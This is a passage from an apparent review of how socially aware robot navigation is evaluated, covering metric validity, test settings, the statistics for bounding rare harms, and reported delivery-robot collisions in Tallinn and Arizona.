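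This metric is a useful addition, but the evidence for it so far comes from simulations of two agents. In a head-on meeting, a robot that simply stops gets no credit, because the person is still walking straight at it. The metric also doesn't measure whether people mind stepping aside.

Real robots can also score alike and get different ratings. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, ran 320 encounters between a wheeled robot and 30 volunteers. They tested eight controllers in eight scenes, with five runs of each combination, and participants rated the robot from 1 to 5. In one scene, the robot passed an oncoming person in a corridor. Two of the controllers were the dynamic window approach and a version with an added social cost:

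| | Plain version | With social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Time to goal | 11.0 s | 11.6 s |
| Path length | 3.9 m | 4.0 m |
| Average distance from the person | 1.87 m | 1.88 m |
| Safety rating | 1.4 | 2.8 |

A metric called social work, which adds up the forces in the social force model, did distinguish between the two, but it was not consistently related to individual ratings elsewhere in the study. With so few runs, the difference in safety ratings was not statistically significant.

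### Whether automatic scores agree with people

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, checked common metrics against human ratings. They showed people top-down videos of robot trips, each with a description of the robot's errand, and asked for a score from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and these scores. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the metric orders the trips exactly as people do, or exactly in reverse, and 0 means no relationship:

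| Metric | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.42 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
| Success | 0.28 |
| Path efficiency | 0.05 |
| Total change of heading | 0.04 |
| Learned metric (SN26) | 0.68 |

The learned metric is a neural network trained on the ratings. Its scores match people's ratings much better than those of any single formula, and they depend on the robot's errand. For example, when a robot is looking for a fire extinguisher, SN26 gives very slow trips a score close to zero.

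The metric is also based on a narrow set of data. About 96% of the trips the researchers collected were simulated, and all took place in small indoor areas. The researchers kept 22 of 49 raters and excluded six of the others because their scores differed too much from the group's average. This rule removes careless raters, but it could also remove someone who needs more space than most people. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could also train policies to score well on such a metric. A developer who did so would need a different metric for testing, because the policy might have learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

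*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, used only real trips. In it, 70 people in Italy, Spain and France rated animations of 24 runs. Distance from the nearest person, time in people's intimate space, time to goal and robot speed each correlated with at least one kind of rating. Path length was of little use, and changes of heading did not predict how smooth people found the motion. Together, the two studies suggest that how close a robot comes to people is a moderately good guide to their opinions, and that how much it turns is a poor one.

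The researchers also sorted the runs into two groups, once by metrics and once by ratings, and compared the groupings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. All eleven metrics together scored −0.04, while the best subset of five scored 0.54. But they had tried all 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs, so much of that 0.54 may be due to luck. They recommend such metrics only for preliminary screening, and note that an animation can't reproduce the feeling of sharing a space with a robot.

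Vision-language models could also serve as the judge. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 participants looked at street and campus scenes with three or four paths drawn on them and picked the path they would take. A model answered the same question 12 times per image. Its two most frequent choices matched the participants' main preferences in most images. But two different paths picked at random would include the most popular one half the time when there are four paths, and two-thirds of the time when there are three, so this is weak evidence of good judgement.

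*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested a related skill, reading people's behaviour near a robot. An expert judged the model correct in 14 of 17 cases that depended on distance, but its descriptions were accurate in only 65 of 108 cases that depended on where people were looking. A model that misreads such cues will probably struggle to tell whether someone is annoyed or just curious.

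### What each test setting leaves out

**Replayed recordings** give every robot the same crowd, with realistic walking. SocNavBench, one of the benchmarks that Francis and colleagues review, replays pedestrians from two well-known datasets. But, as in training, recorded people can't react to the robot, so a tester who counts how often people slow down for it gets zero for every robot. A robot that edges politely toward a gap can also do worse than it would among real people, because nobody in the recording makes room for it.

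The people in these recordings were also avoiding each other, not a robot. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2023) estimated how strongly people avoid a collision from how rarely they let the time to collision get short. Among pedestrians, the estimate rises without limit when a collision is less than 0.3 seconds away. Near a small robot, it levelled off, probably because bumping into one is not very alarming.

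**Reactive simulated crowds** let a tester measure how far people move out of the robot's way, but their reactions have to be programmed, often with ORCA or the social force model. The simulator HuNavSim adds people who are indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive, so testers can try more kinds of encounter. But a simulation can't measure whether people mind having to step aside.

Few benchmarks use people's actual opinions. Of the nine that Francis and colleagues compared, only one, a protocol for experiments with real people, was based entirely on human evaluation. None had a fully validated questionnaire.

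**Staged encounters** use real people, so researchers can ask them what they thought. In the RESONATE trials, researchers mostly told participants to treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision. Participants knew where to walk and that a robot was coming, so the trials left out surprise and distraction. They also left out errors in detecting people, because motion-capture cameras gave the robot everyone's position.

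The trials also included no learned policies. The researchers had planned to test RL but found that most policies trained with social costs failed too often in the real world. SARL made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, although fast decisions are supposed to be an advantage of learned policies.

**Observation in public places** covers people who are late, looking at their phones or walking with children. But encounters can't be repeated exactly, so one robot may do better than another because it met an easier crowd. People who cross the street to avoid the robot may never appear in the data, and those who pass it rarely stop to fill in a questionnaire. Francis and colleagues suggest using public trials to find common problems, then recreating these in a laboratory where researchers can compare robots fairly.

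### Measuring people instead of the robot

Day and Karamouzas avoided some of the problems with robot-centred metrics by measuring how people walked with and without a robot. Their robot was 42 centimetres tall and moved through a university lobby at up to 0.5 metres per second. It used one of three controllers. The first was a later version of CADRL, which learned by RL. The second was NH-TTC, a planner that penalises short times to collision. The third was a program that drove straight to the goal without avoiding anyone.

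Six engineering students took part. The researchers recorded 309 human paths and measured each person's walking speed, travel time, deviation from a straight line and share of time with no collision less than 1.5 seconds away. They expected the two controllers that avoid people to do better than the one that doesn't. The table shows the averages for one of the four scenes they analysed:

| | No robot | Straight line | CADRL | NH-TTC |
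|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 1.13 m/s | 1.05 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 1.01 m/s |
| Travel time | 10.5 s | 11.4 s | 12.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Time with no imminent collision | 99.2% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

In this scene, people walked less efficiently with any of the robots than without one. The straight-line robot had the best averages of the three, but no difference between controllers was statistically significant in any scene. In another scene, where the robot crossed people's paths at a right angle, the straight-line robot had the worst average speed, 0.87 metres per second compared with 1.11 for CADRL and 1.09 for NH-TTC.

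Day and Karamouzas suggest that people quickly realise that a robot driving in a straight line won't react to them, so they make small adjustments early, while a robot that tries to cooperate can leave them unsure what it will do. That would be a problem of legibility, and the explanation is plausible for a slow robot in an open lobby. However, all the paths came from the same six people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the controllers. The study is stronger evidence that a robot slows people down than that all controllers are equally good.

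The RESONATE study was larger and asked people to rate eight controllers on safety, friendliness, naturalness and how well the robot anticipated people's movements. Controllers that kept a greater distance tended to get higher safety ratings in two of the simpler scenes, corridor passing and one of the crossings. In tighter spaces, some controllers that spent a lot of time close to people still got high ratings. The most balanced controller overall was a form of model predictive control with an added cost from the social force model.

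### Who takes part, and how often they have met a robot

The RESONATE participants were Italians aged 20 to 40, 76% of them men, and most were somewhat familiar with robots. Day and Karamouzas recruited graduate students aged 23 to 30 who had no known difficulty walking. Neither study can show how a robot should pass a child or someone with a walking frame.

A somewhat larger sample would not solve this. If one pedestrian in 20 uses a wheelchair, a walking frame or a white cane, a random group of six has a 74% chance of including none of them, and a random group of 30 still has a 21% chance. Researchers would have to recruit disabled people deliberately and report their results separately, so that the overall average doesn't hide them.

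Francis and colleagues recognise that people with different abilities may need different treatment and that norms vary between cultures, but they give little detail on either and say that work on culture is still insufficient. *Metrics vs Surveys* had raters from three countries but analysed their answers together. The dataset behind SN26 records each rater's age, gender and country, so other researchers could look for differences between these groups, but it does not record disability.

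Familiarity with the robot also affects the results. People adapt quickly when they first meet a robot, so a controller tested second may do better simply because participants have had practice. Day and Karamouzas reduced this risk by varying the order of the controllers. But a single session still doesn't show how people will behave after a hundred encounters, when they may be more relaxed or irritated.

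Testing robots on the people who build them is risky because it can make the robots seem safer than they are. Symposium participants described several robots that had a good safety record around their developers and then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

### What the guidelines settle and what they leave open

Francis and colleagues advise developers to combine several tests by rejecting bad policies in simulation, reporting a common set of navigation metrics, and then using validated questionnaires with real people. Researchers should state every radius and time limit they use and publish the spread of results as well as the average. For trials with real robots, Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 runs as a rule of thumb. The RESONATE study had 40 runs per controller, but only five in each scene.

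They also propose a "scenario card" that describes a test so that others can repeat it. The card for a head-on meeting specifies a space wide enough for both to pass, what the robot and the person are trying to do, what counts as success, and which principles to rate. The cards would make studies easier to compare, although two laboratories could still follow the same card with very different participants.

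Papers use different names for the same metric. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* uses "social compliance" for the percentage of time the robot spends within a zone around a person, which other papers call the intrusion ratio. Questionnaires also differ, even between two papers from largely the same team. The one in *Metrics vs Surveys* covered unobtrusiveness and smoothness, while the one in RESONATE covered safety and naturalness.

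Francis and colleagues also leave open how to combine the results into one score. In RESONATE's narrow-turn scene, the plain dynamic window approach succeeded in all five runs and averaged a rating of 2.70 out of 5. Plain model predictive control succeeded in only three runs but averaged 3.85. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first controller scores higher (0.77 to 0.69) if success and ratings count equally, but the second scores higher (0.72 to 0.68) if ratings count for 70%. A hospital and a shopping centre could reasonably choose different weights, and neither has an agreed pass mark.

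## How much tests and deployments show about rare harm

Researchers can measure how closely a robot passes people in every run, but most tests end before a serious injury is likely to happen. The same simple arithmetic shows how much a clean record proves, whether the robot is an arm seating memory cards or one passing people in a corridor.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has a probability p of causing harm, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is

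(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that causes harm in one trial out of ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without any. After 30 clean trials, a tester can therefore treat a rate that high as unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

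p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |

Francis and colleagues suggest 30 runs as a rule of thumb for trials with real robots. That is enough to expose a bad controller, but a robot that hurt someone in one run out of 20 would still complete all 30 without hurting anyone about a fifth of the time. The 100 clean trials on the memory card give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, so a factory seating 1,000 cards a day could still have 30 failures a day.

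Showing that a robot meets a target of one harm in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters without harm. A laboratory that staged 50 a day would need more than 16 years. Ordinary use is much faster. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of the vehicle that Chen and colleagues drove through a university building, and at that rate it would pass 300,000 people in 500 hours. But few of those encounters would be difficult, and someone would have to notice every harm.

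If testers notice only half of all harmful contacts, 1,250 trials with none noticed give an upper bound of 0.48% on the rate of harmful contact, twice the 0.24% that would apply if they noticed every one.

A robot also has to be considerably safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly one in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without harm. To have an even chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 430,000. The robot can still pass after one harm, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470,000 encounters in all.

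### Why many trials count for less

The derivation assumes that trials are independent, but tests on real robots seldom are. Suppose a delivery robot crosses 50 junctions ten times each without a failure. If the layout of a few junctions always makes the robot fail and the others never do, repeat crossings add no information. The 500 crossings then count as only 50 independent trials, and the team can conclude only that the robot fails at no more than about 6% of junctions.

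Most cases lie somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. A standard correction is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials at each site and ρ measures how alike the outcomes at one site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten trials per junction and ρ at 0.1, the 500 crossings count as about 263, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. The awkward part is that a team with no failures has no data from which to estimate ρ.

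Moving the robot to a new site does more damage. Suppose it completes 500 trips in a quiet residential district without harming anyone, and the operator then sends it on 20% of its trips to a business district. The old trips bound the rate at 0.6% for the other 80%. For the new district they give no bound at all, so the strict limit on the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.5%

No one expects the robot to injure someone on every trip downtown. An engineer might reasonably assume that the new district is at most five times as dangerous as the old one, which lowers the overall limit to about 1.1%. Almost all of that reduction comes from the assumption, and none of it comes from the trips.

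Retraining raises the same difficulty. If a team spreads 1,250 clean trials evenly over five versions of a policy, only the last 250 test the version it will deploy, and they give a bound of 1.2%. This is arguably too strict, because a new version usually resembles the old one. The team could count each earlier trial as, say, a fifth of a trial, which would give the equivalent of 450 trials and a bound of 0.67%, but it can't determine from the test data whether a fifth is right. Neural networks trained in similar ways can differ unexpectedly. For example, six of the eight policies of Malmir and colleagues stood still in an empty room.

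Planners and safety filters have a modest advantage here. An engineer who changes one margin in a planner can often show which situations the change affects and keep the existing evidence for the rest. This is harder with a neural network because retraining adjusts all of its connections at once.

Teams can also fool themselves by testing until something passes. A policy that causes harm in 10% of trials has a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without harm. If a team retrains it ten times without making it any safer, and runs 30 trials after each attempt, there is a 35% chance that at least one version passes. A report that describes only the last 30 trials would look like good evidence of safety. To avoid this, the team has to fix the number of trials and the version in advance, or report every attempt.

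### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can provide many more runs than real trials can, but it relies on simulated people. Even in simulation, measuring rare events takes a lot of computing. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs to see roughly 100 failures, which takes about 10 million ordinary runs, nearly all of them uneventful.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failures directly. In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator decides when a pedestrian speeds up or how wrong a sensor reading is. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses these disturbances, and its goal is to make the robot fail in the most probable way. At each step it collects

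log(probability of the chosen disturbance)

and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is usually smaller when the run came close to one, which gives the program something to learn from. The program can use RL for this, since an early disturbance may pay off only several steps later.

Suppose a simulated delivery robot hits someone if a pedestrian makes either three slightly unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or one bizarre move with a probability of 0.0001. The three moves together have a probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9, while the bizarre move scores −9.2. The search therefore ranks the three moves higher. They are more likely to cause an accident and probably harder for an engineer to think of.

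In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Deep RL found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator. The search doesn't require access to the controller's internals, so a tester can use it on a planner or a neural network.

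A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. If the search produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, the collision rate in ordinary use is not necessarily 5%, because an opponent was steering the pedestrians during the search. The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the total failure rate either. If that probability is one in a billion and there are 10,000 similar ways to fail, the total rate is one in 100,000, but with 10 million ways to fail it is one in 100. When the search finds no failures, the robot may be safe or the search may have been poor.

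Importance sampling does estimate frequency. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in harm

Here N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of run x in ordinary conditions, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps in front of the robot without looking, and the robot hits 1% of those who do and nobody else. The true collision rate is then one in 100,000. The tester makes half of the simulated pedestrians step out. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 do so and the robot hits about 50 of them. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs, 500 times as many, to produce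 50 collisions.

The number of runs needed falls by less when the tester doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, also from 2018, Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues estimated how often a self-driving system would have an accident on a simulated motorway. Their program had to learn which traffic conditions to make more common, and it was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation. A twentyfold reduction would turn 10 million runs into 500,000, which is very useful to testers with enough computers to run them.

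The estimate is still only as accurate as p. If one in 200 pedestrians steps out without looking, the robot in the example is five times as dangerous as the tester calculated, and extra runs will not reveal the error. Such rates have to come from observing real streets. Events that the simulator leaves out have a probability of zero under both p and q, so neither method can find them. For example, a simulated junction without an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic lights cannot show how one would affect a robot's cameras.

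### A collision in Tallinn and a lawsuit in Arizona

Real deployments include everything that simulators leave out, although their failures reach the public mostly through news reports and lawsuits.

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The robot carried the brand of Bolt, a delivery platform, but Starship Technologies developed and operated it. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that a camera on the bus recorded the collision and showed the robot being pushed across the road. Starship accepts that the robot misread the signal. A Chinese news report, *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (凤凰网, 2026), says that Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that the company would fix it.

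The city's transport company and Starship disagree about what happened next. The transport company says that the robot left before the police arrived and that this may have been an offence. According to The Machine Record, Starship replied that the robot's telemetry showed it moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Reports also differ on the number of injuries. Daily Baltic, relaying Estonia's public broadcaster, gives "up to nine", while *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) gives "at least nine". A member of the transport company's board said that the police still had to establish the facts, and The Machine Record's entry relies only on press reports, with no document from a regulator or court. Starship's account of the cause is therefore not an official finding.

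Starship also routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. That was a sensible precaution, but an accident-free month on the new routes would be no evidence that the robots can now read that signal.

In September 2023, a Starship robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, and she sued the company in 2026. She says she waited for the robot to pass and walked behind it, and that it then reversed into her. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that, according to the campus police, the robot drove away and then reversed a second time. Starship gave the police the robot's video. According to the police report, the footage confirmed her description, says a 2024 news article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee*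 (2024).

So there is good evidence that the robot hit her, but other parts of the case are still allegations. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and the lawsuit adds a spinal fracture diagnosed later. *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026) reports that she blames the robot for "severe and permanent injuries", and KYMA reports that she accuses Starship of failing to operate it safely. A court has to decide those questions. The police report doesn't settle them, because the officer filed it as an information report on a "field contact" (Van Buhler, 2023, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, heading).

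It is not publicly known whether an RL policy controlled either robot, so neither case is evidence for or against RL. The Arizona case is still relevant because backing away is a common fallback in this field. The safety filter in the corridor example backs away from an approaching person, which is safe only if the robot can detect anyone behind it.

Less is known about other incidents. Cortright mentions a New Jersey man who says he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company because a robot allegedly hit him on his bicycle. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records robots breaking the glass of bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, with no reported injuries. The entry attributes the crashes to the robots' AI navigation, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and therefore weak evidence about the cause.

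### Deliveries, miles and missing denominators

Aaviksoo said of the Tallinn collision that "exceptional situations do occur". The public accounts of these incidents give no injury rate per crossing, kilometre or delivery, so they don't show how exceptional such situations are.

The only measure of exposure comes from Starship's website. According to 凤凰网's account of it, the company's robots have made more than 10 million deliveries and are 99% autonomous. If the two known incidents with injuries were the only ones in 10 million deliveries, the rate would be one per 5 million, with a 95% upper bound of about one per 1.6 million (6.3/n for two events in n deliveries).

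That calculation is valid only if every injury became public, which is unlikely. The parking attendant's fall reached the press months after it happened, and reached a court almost three years after. If the public hears of one injury in 50, the two known incidents mean there were about 100 injuries, or one per 100,000 deliveries. Starship may have much better figures, since its robots record video and telemetry, but outsiders can't calculate an injury rate from what it has published.

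The total also combines deliveries by different software versions in different places. A company that has delivered meals on quiet campuses for years has learned little about rush hour in a capital city, for the same reason that 500 trips in a residential district gave no bound for a business district.

If the 99% figure refers to distance, a human operator would still control the robot for 15 metres of a 1,500-metre delivery, enough to cross a fairly wide road. If operators step in mainly at the hardest points, the safety record reflects the work of both robots and operators, and doesn't show how safe the robots would be alone. KYMA quotes a lawyer who says that Arizona requires a person to monitor delivery robots remotely, and that each robot must have at least $100,000 of insurance.

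Self-driving cars show how much a long record helps. Waymo's cars have covered roughly 270 million driverless miles. If a kind of accident had never happened in that distance, the rule of three would put its rate at no more than one per 90 million miles.

No public total for pavement robots allows the same calculation. If Starship's deliveries averaged 2 kilometres, 10 million of them would come to about 12 million miles, less than 5% of Waymo's distance. Research trials are smaller still. The planner SICNav-Diffusion was tested over 8.86 kilometres (about 5.5 miles) outdoors.

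Waymo's record also can't substitute for a delivery robot's, however many miles it covers, because the risks per mile are different on roads and pavements. Cars mostly keep to lanes, away from pedestrians, while a delivery robot may pass dozens of people within arm's reach per mile. The robot therefore has many more chances to touch someone, but each contact is usually much less dangerous. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 34 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 169,000 for a 2-tonne car at 13 metres per second.

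A robot's low energy limits only the harm it does by hitting someone. In Tallinn, the passengers fell because a bus braked, and the robot's weight had little to do with it. The most useful denominator for that danger is the number of road crossings with traffic lights. If each delivery included four, 10 million deliveries would include 40 million. A company would also have to count how many the robots made on their own, how many were at night, and how often a robot entered on red when no bus was coming.
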